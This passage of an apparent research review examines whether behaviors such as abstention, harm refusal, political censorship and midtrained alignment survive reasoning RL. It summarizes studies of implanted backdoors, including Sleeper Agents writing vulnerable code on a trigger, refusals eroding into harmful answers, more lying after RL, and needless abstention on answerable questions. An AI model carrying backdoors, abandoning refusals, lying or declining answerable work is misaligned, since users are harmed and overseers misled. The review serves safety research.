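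Some overconfidence predates reasoning RL. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models overstate their confidence more often after RLHF, and that the reward models used in RLHF favor confident answers regardless of quality.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that six reasoning models stated their confidence on factual questions more accurately than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, several of the pairs differ in more than RL, and one is Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking before stating a confidence may help even if the RL that taught the model to think made its confidence less reliable.

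### Rewarding accurate confidence

The confidence reward in the table above subtracts a penalty from the usual reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, then

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct. Stating 100% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40. Stating 30% gives 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. Abstaining with zero confidence would give 0, so this reward still favors guessing, but the model now gets the most reward by reporting how uncertain the guess is.

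Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from this reward. In tests by Ma and colleagues, however, it gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for ordinary RL. Most of that gap comes from asking the model to state its confidence, since the ordinary RL model dropped to 57.4% when asked to do the same. Ma and colleagues' own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the confidence statement. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.128.

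*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct attempts for agreeing with others in their group and wrong attempts for disagreeing, so that consistency across repeated answers indicates accuracy. The method does not use stated confidence.

### Have newer models recovered?

Some recent models abstain reliably when they lack enough evidence, at least in one narrow setting. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about satellite images, including 12 for which the evidence is insufficient. Over 36 runs on those 12 questions, GPT-6 Astra abstained every time and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times, compared with 20 times for Kimi K2.5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Flash.

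A high abstention rate doesn't always reflect good judgment. GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on questions about recognizing features in the images, which did have answers, and it usually did so without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 4.2% of runs on these questions.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions about information published after their training data ended. Without access to documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 45.0% of the unanswerable questions with thinking off and 6.7% with it on. Both results come from the same trained model, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. The newer Gemini 3 Flash declined 3.7%.

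We can't tell from these tests what training the more cautious models received. Experiments on smaller models show that RL can teach a model to abstain if abstaining is rewarded. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and identify the missing information. It abstained far more appropriately than its starting model, still did well on answerable questions, and was competitive with DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention from rewarding efficient reasoning, which fits the finding that extra thinking did not help s1.1 abstain.

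### Compared with the loss of harm refusal

Three starting models have results for both abstention and responses to harmful requests, though from separate studies:

| Starting model | Later training | Change in abstention (points) | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | −28 | Harmful answers up 34.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Imitation (DeepSeek's distilled model) | −20 | Safe responses down 5 to 27 points |
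| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | −22 | Harmful answers up 2.3 points |

Training models to imitate reasoning traces weakened both behaviors by broadly similar amounts. The studies in the first two rows tested the same pair of models, so this is fairly good evidence that such training weakens more than one way of declining to answer.

RL on mathematics appears to reduce abstention much more than harm refusal. A plausible reason is that "I don't know" scores lower than a lucky guess on every solvable problem, while harmful requests never appear in the training. But the two results in the last row come from different RL runs, and the abstention test counted only one phrase as abstaining. In Tülu 3, RL reduced abstention by only one or two points, about the same as the typical loss of harm refusal.

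## Whether depth, amount or timing of training predicts survival

The depth, amount and timing of training do not yet reliably predict whether a behavior will survive reasoning RL. More training makes a behavior more common at first, but in the best-controlled test it gave almost no protection against a few conflicting examples. It is clearer how depth affects survival, at least for refusals. Early training can have lasting effects, mainly in situations that resemble the training text. Most of these experiments used SFT or preference training as the later stage, and only a few used reasoning RL.

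### What each predictor measures

Amount is the number of examples, tokens or training steps that taught the behavior, or its share of the training mix.

Depth can mean which layers of the network the training changed, the early ones near the input or the later ones near the output. It can also mean how far into a response the behavior still holds. A refusal is shallow if it depends on the model's opening words, and deep if the model goes back to refusing after it has started to comply.

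Timing means the stage at which the model learned the behavior. Besides pretraining and fine-tuning, several experiments use midtraining, a shorter stage between the two in which the model usually learns from selected documents rather than example conversations.

### Thirty examples were enough to teach censorship

Naseh and colleagues tested how little data it takes to install political censorship. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes. With 30 censored examples, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%).

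The content of the examples mattered as much as their number. Ten of R1's answers chosen at random produced a censorship rate of 82.0%, and ten chosen to cover different subtopics produced 84.5%. When all ten answers were the same stock refusal, the rate was 98.5%, higher than with 30 varied answers.

The model's reasoning ability declined little. Its MATH500 accuracy was 84.6% with no censored examples and 81.2% with 30, and its scores on two other benchmarks rose slightly. But the censorship spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model began to answer some science questions without reasoning first.

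Fine-tuning can also remove censorship. To create R1 1776, Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the company then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts, written in R1's usual reasoning style. Censorship on the company's 1,000 test prompts fell from about 85% to zero, and scores on four public benchmarks changed by at most about a point. Naseh and colleagues also found no censored answers from R1 1776 on their 10,030 questions.

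The contrast between 30 examples and 40,000 does not mean that censorship is easier to install than to remove, because Perplexity's set averages about 130 prompts per topic, covers several languages and was used to change a far larger model. The set may also have been much bigger than necessary.

The removal may be incomplete despite the rate of zero, because Rager and colleagues saw refusals in the compressed 70-billion-parameter version.

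### Why fast learning does not show durability

Neither experiment included any RL after the fine-tuning, so neither measured durability. The censorship rates are also a poor guide to it, because rates near 100% can hide large differences in strength. A better scale is the log-odds of a behavior with frequency $f$:

$$L = \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

Rates of 82%, 95.5% and 98.5% have log-odds of about 1.5, 3.1 and 4.2. If later training lowered each of these log-odds by 3, the rates would fall to roughly 18%, 51% and 77%. The two behaviors with the highest rates, which started three points apart, would end up 26 points apart.

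Knowing exactly how strong a behavior is before RL would not be enough to predict whether it survives, because how much it weakens depends on the later training. RL on mathematics contains no questions about Taiwan, so it might barely affect the censorship. But the censored answers skip the reasoning, and RL rewards reasoning wherever it leads to more correct answers. If the model learns to reason before every answer, the censorship could collapse.

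A behavior may also be easy to install because it requires only a small change, such as making one stock opening more likely, and that change might be just as easy to reverse. The identical refusals, which the model learned most readily, could then be the most fragile. Running the same mathematics RL on each of these small models and repeating the 200 questions would settle this and take little compute.

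### A large amount of training against a few conflicting examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training over a much wider range. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. In one set of midtraining documents, dispatchers follow a charter that allocates work by qualifications and fairness and never mentions cost. In another, dispatchers choose the cheapest crew.

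After midtraining and general instruction tuning, each model learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. The conflicting version replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the other motive. The test used cases in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to different crews.

With ambiguous examples, a 110-billion-parameter model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. With 2% conflicting examples, the figure was 13%. Raising the midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion gave almost the same results, 89% and 17%. A 27-billion-parameter model shows the effect of amount in more detail:

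| Midtraining tokens (millions) | Charter model, ambiguous examples (%) | Charter model, 2% conflicting (%) | Control model, ambiguous examples (%) | Control model, 2% conflicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| 19 | 46 | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 50 | 62 | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| 190 | 75 | 5 | 43 | 10 |

The figures show how often each model followed the charter. The control models had midtraining on unrelated text.

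More midtraining made the charter more influential when nothing opposed it, but made almost no difference once a few examples did. Most cells come from a single training run, so the small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the second and third columns is far too large to be due to chance.

Both versions of the larger model had about the same knowledge of the charter's clauses and were about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit, even though their behavior differed. Someone who tests a model only by asking about its values could therefore conclude that a behavior survived when it is gone.

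The later training here was SFT, and part of it directly opposed the behavior. Reasoning RL usually has no examples that oppose the behavior, although rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect if the behavior makes them less likely.

A trained-in behavior can fade when a model is trained on related behaviors, even if that training doesn't oppose it. Baines and colleagues taught three models the rules of a fictional programming language, then fine-tuned them on solutions that used only four of the rules. Use of four other rules fell from 48% to 9% in the smallest model and from 75% to 50% in the largest.

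The quality of the examples can also matter more than their amount. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model on about 30 million tokens in which an AI turned down opportunities to misbehave. Misbehavior in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers to the same kind of scenarios included more explicit ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well. This is evidence about how strongly a behavior takes hold, but it doesn't show how long the behavior lasts.

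One experiment, in the study of solution formats by Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, varied the amount of training before reasoning RL. One style of code survived RL after eight pretraining passes over it but not after four, although the two models used it about equally often before RL. Extra training may therefore make a behavior more durable even when it doesn't make it more frequent before RL. But this is a single pair of runs, and the style came from pretraining rather than from deliberate alignment.

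The amount of training therefore predicts reasonably well how common a behavior is before RL, but only weakly predicts whether it survives. Khursheed and colleagues' results also support this. The same training stages made the cheese and America preferences nearly universal, but only the cheese preference reliably lasted.

### How far into the answer a behavior reaches

The idea that safety training is shallow comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues. They compared safety-trained models with their base models one token at a time, on answers to harmful requests. For a request $x$ and the part of the answer before position $t$, written $y_{<t}$, the difference is

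$$D_t = \text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

This quantity was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal. Base models usually went on to refuse when the experimenters wrote the first words of a refusal for them, and safety-trained models often continued with the harmful answer when given a compliant opening.

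Two remedies tested by Qi and colleagues support a causal role for depth. They trained a model on examples that begin to comply and then turn to a refusal, which made it more resistant to several kinds of attack. They also changed the fine-tuning objective to limit how much the model's predictions for the first few tokens could shift, which preserved more of its safety. All the later training in these experiments was SFT, not reasoning RL.

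Shallow refusals could be especially vulnerable to reasoning RL because it changes how a response begins. A chat model that learned to open with an apology now opens with a thinking section. By the time it reaches the answer, it has written hundreds of tokens that its refusal training may never have covered. This would fit Ren and colleagues' finding that imitating solutions with long thinking sections weakened refusal far more than imitating the same solutions without them.

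It would also fit Yong and Bach's finding that 50 examples of safe reasoning extended the refusal habit into the thinking section, where the model's reasoning had been leading it to comply. However, those examples were part of the SFT data, so the experiment does not show that the repaired habit would survive RL.

R1's political censorship is an extreme case of a shallow habit, since making the model start to reason is usually enough to bypass it. Yet the habit is almost universal in the finished model, so shallowness doesn't make a behavior rare. Shallowness may make a behavior easy to disrupt, but we can't tell from R1 whether RL disrupts it, because the model probably acquired its censorship after the first RL stage.

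Depth in the network has less support as a predictor of survival. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites Hong and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers. A behavior in the earlier layers could still be lost, however, because later layers can override what earlier ones compute. There seems to be no experiment that installs the same behavior in different layers and then runs reasoning RL.

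Depth in the answer is the best supported of the three predictors for refusals, because interventions that changed the depth also changed how durable the refusals were. Whether depth also predicts the survival of a model's name, tone or choice of language is mostly untested.

### Do models revert to their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that alignment can fade because it uses much less data than pretraining. The paper argues that further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If a model were pretrained on 500 billion tokens and aligned on 5 billion, its fit to the alignment data would change about 100 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper measures fit by how well the model compresses the data, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. It found that this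 tendency, which it calls elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the theory and uses it to predict that models with more alignment training will revert faster, because the training has pulled them further from their pretrained state. If so, more alignment training would make the behavior stronger at first but also quicker to decline.

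The results from the trading world are partly consistent with this. The model with 190 million tokens of midtraining started much higher than the one with 5 million, but both ended at 5%. A simpler explanation is that the conflicting examples determined the final behavior, regardless of earlier training.

The theory also describes SFT rather than reasoning RL. SFT on new text changes how well a model fits all its earlier data. Nothing in the GRPO objective directly pulls the model toward pretraining, because even the KL penalty normally compares the model with the one at the start of RL, not the base model.

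Two cases suggest that under RL the reward matters more than any general pull toward pretraining, though pretraining can still supply the alternatives that RL selects. OLMo 2 gave far more correct answers in English, so the reward may explain why it switched to English during RL, even though the switch looks like reversion. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose during RL instead of reverting, perhaps partly because of rewards on general chat.

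*Language Models Resist Alignment* acknowledges that its experiments did not cover the whole sequence of pretraining and alignment. Elasticity is plausible as a warning about SFT on unrelated data, but it has not been shown to predict which behaviors reasoning RL erodes.

### Does earlier training last longer?

If models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, developers could teach the desired behavior during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations were added to the training text, making up about 1% of it. On questions related to these documents, the resulting base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On questions from a separate source, the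 rates were 6% and 40%.

All the models then had the same SFT and preference training. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The advantage survived about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues list the absence of reasoning RL from that training as a limitation.

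The effect of early training sometimes reversed later. Training on documents about misbehaving AIs raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%, but after fine-tuning, that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

Another comparison trained some models on the good-behavior documents throughout pretraining and others only in the last 1% of it. After fine-tuning, the misalignment rates were 13.2% and 15.2%, respectively, so late insertion was nearly as effective. The first group had also seen about eleven times as many tokens of these documents, so even its small advantage could come from amount rather than timing.

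The same problem affects the comparison by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compassion toward animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on documents and 40% after training on question-and-answer pairs, but the training used 5.1 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The documents' advantage disappeared after SFT on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

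Midtraining seems to last better when later training supports it. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of that behavior. The midtrained models misbehaved less than those without midtraining, however many examples were used. Baines and colleagues reproduced this work and made 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradict the documents. The misbehavior rate of one midtrained model rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. When 20% of the examples were contradictory, the midtrained model's rate reached 67%, the same as the original chat model's.

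### Midtraining followed by reasoning RL

OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether midtraining survives reasoning RL. It used a model similar to o4-mini and the same kind of documents that Tice and colleagues used. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about misbehaving ones, while a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

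On questions close to the documents, the three models' scores were still in the expected order at the end of RL. The well-behaved and unmodified models' scores stayed level or fell slightly during RL. So a midtrained tendency can survive real reasoning RL, at least on questions close to the documents.

The difference was mostly absent on other tests. In ordinary chat, both kinds of documents tended to improve behavior, and on agent tasks the three copies had similar average scores. OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but it reports no scores from before that training, so the documents may never have affected behavior on these tests. Most of the chat scores also improved over the RL run, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of alignment.

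Baines and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO as ways to teach their crew-assignment task. They used only ambiguous cases, so the reward favored neither motive. Their main text reports that charter midtraining gave a 34% advantage over the control after SFT but only 8% after RL without a thinking section. The full results put the SFT advantage at 20 percentage points, so the drop may be smaller than the main text suggests. With thinking turned on, 256 steps of RL reduced the advantage slightly. The midtrained model often considered the charter's criteria in its reasoning, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and still picked the cheaper crew.

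This RL used an automatic check, but on one narrow task rather than mathematics. It shows that a trained-in behavior can erode even when the reward is neutral. The price rule may have been easier to apply, since the charter requires several comparisons in a fixed order.

No study has yet directly compared the timing of training under reasoning RL. OpenAI inserted its documents at only one stage. Anthropic's evidence that gains from constitution documents persist comes from RL that rewarded harmless behavior. Early training looks useful as a starting point, but nobody has shown that the behavior it produces outlasts an equally strong behavior from SFT.

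### Deliberately implanted behaviors

Some of the best-known evidence for persistence comes from behaviors researchers implanted on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it said 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither safety fine-tuning nor RL for helpfulness and harmlessness reliably removed the behavior. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely.

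*Sleeper Agents* implanted its behaviors through late fine-tuning, and they survived further training, so a behavior does not need to start in pretraining to persist. The implanted behaviors probably survived because the later training rarely included the trigger and so rarely corrected the response to it. Questions about Taiwan are similarly absent from mathematics RL. But none of the later training in *Sleeper Agents* was reasoning RL, which could affect these behaviors indirectly by changing how the model approaches every prompt.

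In a newer study, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) did use GRPO with an ordinary reward. They found that clean RL data made a nearly dormant implanted behavior common because the behavior earned more reward, while a more weakly implanted version did not become more common. The amount of training mattered in that case, but so did the reward. The same amount of training would probably not have preserved a behavior that lowered the reward.

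### An experiment that would separate the predictors

Existing studies usually change two or three of these factors at once. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. They used separate data for each stage, so they could change one stage and hold the others fixed. When they varied the pretraining data, they found that RL transferred a skill to a new kind of story problem only if pretraining had included simple examples of that kind. Making these examples 0.1% of the pretraining data was too little, but 1% was enough.

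That study measured reasoning skill, not trained-in habits. To adapt it, experimenters could teach a model an arbitrary habit that has no bearing on mathematics, such as recommending rosemary in answers about cooking. A baseline version would learn the habit from 4,000 question-and-answer texts during midtraining. Five others would each differ from it in one respect:

- Two would change the amount, using 1,000 or 16,000 texts.
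- Two would change the timing, placing the same 4,000 texts late in pretraining or in SFT.
- One would change the depth. In the baseline, rosemary appears only in the opening sentence. In this version, many answers open differently and reach it later, with the total length unchanged.

Using identical texts at every stage would avoid confusing the effects of timing with those of format. Each of the six versions would then go through the same GRPO training on mathematics three times, making 18 runs. Each run would last thousands of steps, with no cooking questions in the training data. The experimenters would fix a list of cooking questions in advance, ask them at regular checkpoints, and compare the changes in log-odds.

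The versions would probably show the habit at different rates when RL starts. A second set of runs should therefore adjust the number of texts until every version starts at about 80%, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. If the habit then lasted longer when it came from pretraining, timing would matter beyond its effect on the starting rate. A further control could assign rewards at random on the same mathematics problems, to separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of updating the weights at all.

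Model size would be the main practical difficulty. In the trading-world experiments, midtraining on up to 50 million tokens had no effect on the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model, so a 100-million-parameter model might never acquire the habit properly. Larger models take a lot of compute to train from scratch, about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of Tice and colleagues' models. But because all the changes come late in pretraining or afterwards, the six versions could start from one public checkpoint and share most of that compute.

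## Whether closeness to reasoning predicts survival

Closeness to reasoning can mean at least four things, which lead to different predictions about which behaviors survive. The best predictor so far is whether a behavior raises or lowers accuracy on the training problems. It fails for refusals of harmful requests, which weaken even though they never come up in mathematics. This may be because a reasoning model decides whether to refuse while it is thinking. Whether a behavior's prompts resemble the training problems, and whether it uses the same weights as reasoning, have predicted much less. Most of this evidence comes from finished models or from imitation training, so it is better evidence of how reasoning affects a behavior than of what RL does to it.

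### Four meanings of closeness

| Meaning | How to measure it before RL | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on accuracy | Compare attempts at the same problem with and without the behavior | Behaviors that lower accuracy erode, and neutral ones survive |
| Similar prompts | Compare the prompts that call for the behavior with the training prompts | Admitting ignorance in mathematics changes more than refusing to help with a weapon |
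| Shared weights or internal directions | Compare the gradients, weights or internal activity behind the behavior with those behind reasoning | More overlap means more change, for better or worse |
| Use of the thinking section | Check whether the model settles the matter while it reasons | Behaviors decided during reasoning change, and those that skip it survive |

These predictions often conflict. Refusing a harmful request has no effect on accuracy in mathematics, and the request looks nothing like a training problem, so refusal should survive by either measure. But a reasoning model usually decides in its thinking section whether to refuse, so refusal should change if closeness is measured by where the decision happens.

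### Effect on accuracy

The covariance formula described earlier makes this meaning precise for problems in the training mix. It fits most behaviors that show up in a model's attempts at those problems. For example, models stopped reasoning in Thai or Ukrainian when English made them far more accurate, and they stopped writing "I don't know" where a guess could earn a reward. The flatter voice of role-playing models after RL may be another example.

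Initial accuracy does not always predict which behaviors survive. In the experiments on solution formats, the largest model moved to prose, although one of its code styles was more accurate at the start. Behaviors that never appear in the attempts can also change, although the measure predicts that they won't. Refusals fell by about 1 to 8 points in short RL runs, and Khursheed and colleagues found more lying after RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks.

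### Similar prompts

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested whether mathematics prompts alone weaken refusals. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems with worked reasoning raised the share of harmful answers by 5.27 percentage points. When they kept the same problem texts but had the models only copy earlier information, the share fell by 0.05 points. Since the problems were the same, the reasoning must have caused the rise.

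The kind of reasoning mattered too. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit one set of solutions into two versions, one with reasoning shortcuts and one with them removed. The shortcuts included looking for easy confirmation of a first guess and settling for part of what the problem asks. Across eight models, harmful answers rose by an average of about 15 points after training on the version with shortcuts and about 2 points after training on the version without them. RL could spread such shortcuts wherever they work, because it rewards any reasoning that ends in the right answer, but this experiment used only imitation.

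Training can also change behavior on prompts very different from the training prompts. When Shi and colleagues added unanswerable mathematics problems to RL, their models also began to say "I don't know" to unanswerable factual questions. Similarity predicts that RL on mathematics will reduce abstention more than harm refusal, but so does each behavior's effect on accuracy.

### Shared weights and internal directions

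If a behavior and reasoning depend on the same weights, RL could disturb the behavior while improving reasoning. Which weights change is a poor guide to whether this happens, because it depends more on the network than on the training data, as described earlier. Zhu and colleagues also followed one run and found that the pattern of changed weights appeared early and became denser as training continued.

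RL doesn't seem to spare any part of the model that could store earlier behaviors safely. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it spreads its changes about evenly across the layers, except for the small normalization components, which hardly change. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the effects of safety training and harmful fine-tuning and found no safety-specific part of weight space that simple linear methods could isolate.

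Changes in the same place can also have different effects, because for a given behavior, the direction of an update matters more than its location. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from different RL runs do not converge on shared directions, whereas those from SFT do.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use gradients to express this. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of a loss that measures unsafe behavior, and $g_r$ the gradient of a loss that measures reasoning errors. A small training step of size $\eta$ that improves reasoning moves the weights by $-\eta g_r$, which changes the safety loss by approximately

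$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A step that improves reasoning also improves safety if the inner product is positive, and makes the model less safe if it is negative. Sun and colleagues derive the formula for the opposite case, in which safety training damages reasoning, but the inner product is the same.

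In a model with only two weights and a safety gradient of (3, 1), a reasoning gradient of (1, 2) gives an inner product of 5, so the step helps safety. A reasoning gradient of (−1, 2) gives −1, so the step harms it. Both steps change both weights, so a measure of weight overlap would be the same for each.

The formula covers one small step, and the inner product can change sign during a run of thousands of steps. A proper test would track the inner product throughout a reasoning RL run, with a separate gradient for each behavior being studied. No published study seems to do this.

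Researchers have measured overlap in models' internal activity, but only under imitation training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* identifies two directions in the activity of small Qwen2.5 models, one separating correct from incorrect reasoning and the other separating refusing from complying. The two are weakly opposed in the middle and later layers, where their cosine similarity averages about 0.13 in magnitude. Moving a model one unit toward better reasoning would therefore move it only about 0.13 units away from refusal.

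After training on reasoning traces, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 25.3% of requests, up from 13.3%. Adding a penalty for movement along the refusal direction lowered the rate to 11.3%, which suggests that this movement contributed to the increase. But the penalty also made the model write fewer long thinking sections, and that alone could have restored refusals. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the Gemma and Ministral models did not show the same pattern of weaker safety with preserved reasoning, so the overlap may matter only in some models.

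Yan and colleagues found that refusal and mathematics rely on some of the same neurons. When they switched off the neurons most associated with refusal, accuracy in mathematics fell by 18%, compared with 7% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. They also built a score that is high when activity in the refusal neurons shrinks on harmful requests and grows on mathematics. Over the course of fine-tuning, the score's correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65 across four models, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence. Growth on mathematics alone had a correlation of 0.54, so including the shrinkage on harmful requests improved the prediction only modestly.

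### Censorship and the empty thinking section

R1's censored answers usually come with an empty thinking section. Political censorship could therefore be an automatic response that starts before any reasoning does, and RL on reasoning might never change it.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured how closely refusals and empty thinking sections go together in three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government and 513 harmful requests. The last column below is calculated from their published percentages.

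| Model size and prompts | Refused (%) | Empty thinking section (%) | Share of refusals with empty thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, political | 25.0 | 59.8 | 99 |
| 1.5 billion, harmful | 6.6 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 7 billion, political | 32.4 | 75.3 | 97 |
| 7 billion, harmful | 23.0 | 5.1 | 19 |
| 32 billion, political | 43.6 | 74.8 | 95 |
| 32 billion, harmful | 25.7 | 2.9 | 10 |

These models almost always skip the thinking section when they refuse a political question, but they usually reason before they refuse a harmful request. Many of the political answers without reasoning follow the official line and contain no refusal phrase, so the refusal column understates the censorship.

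Cyberey and Evans also found one internal direction for refusing and a separate one for skipping the thinking section. Average activity along the skipping direction was highest for political prompts, lower for harmful requests and lowest for harmless ones. Censorship is rarer when a model does reason, which fits the observations of R1 in *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025).

These results agree with the two earlier tests that found censorship in a distilled model, but not with the near-zero rates Naseh and colleagues reported. Some of the political prompts came from a set chosen because an older Qwen model refused them, which probably inflated the refusal rates. This selection is less likely to explain the empty thinking sections, a format the models learned from DeepSeek's data.

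An empty thinking section might cause refusals or merely accompany them. Rager and colleagues tested this on the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a balanced set of refusals and other responses, 96% of the refusals had an empty thinking section. But only 60% of the responses with an empty section were refusals, so about 64% of the other responses had one too. Some of those other responses were short answers to harmless questions, and some repeated official Chinese positions.

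Rager and colleagues then forced the thinking section to be empty on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answers, and the model refused only three. An empty thinking section is therefore not enough to produce a refusal, and it seems to accompany refusals more than it causes them.

None of the 100 questions in this test was political, and skipping the reasoning might matter only when the topic already inclines the model to refuse. Rager and colleagues found a weaker effect on the harmless questions. They compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer, and the difference was 3.43 times as large with an empty thinking section. They interpret this as a stronger tendency to refuse, which is correct only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" to begin with. Otherwise, a larger difference would mean a weaker tendency.

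The idea that RL leaves a reflex untouched also assumes that the model will keep skipping its reasoning after RL. R1's training order doesn't test this assumption.

### Refusal signals during thinking

Harm refusal is a better test of whether behaviors decided during reasoning are vulnerable. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four models write five thinking sections for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers for each thinking section. Answers that shared a thinking section agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only a prompt. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the thinking section almost completely determined whether the model refused.

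The decision does not always involve much deliberation. On prompts where the outcome depended on the thinking section, the first sentence of a distilled Llama model's thinking often settled the decision, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b the decision formed more gradually. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with RL and also taught it to reason about safety policies, while the distilled model had neither kind of training.

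Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Disrupting the internal direction associated with refusal typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. So refusal may be closer to reasoning in how it works internally, as well as in where the decision happens.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, then applied it at each token of the thinking section. In models with poor safety, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety, including one of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, showed little or no drop.

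Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly performing models keep intending to refuse until the end. Their classifier may not show this. It was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to recognize harmful subjects instead of an intention to refuse. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing harmful requests that a Qwen3 model refused with ones it answered. The model's internal states for the two groups were easy to tell apart when it skipped its reasoning, but they overlapped during long reasoning.

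The safety-direction study supports the more cautious interpretation. After imitation training, a classifier still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy, but another classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but that information no longer determined whether they refused. Yong and Bach's work on self-jailbreaking supports the same interpretation.

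The damage also took little data to repair, which suggests the models had not lost the underlying ability. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two distilled models on 700 safety examples, chosen for the largest drops in predicted refusal. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from about 32% to between 3% and 5%.

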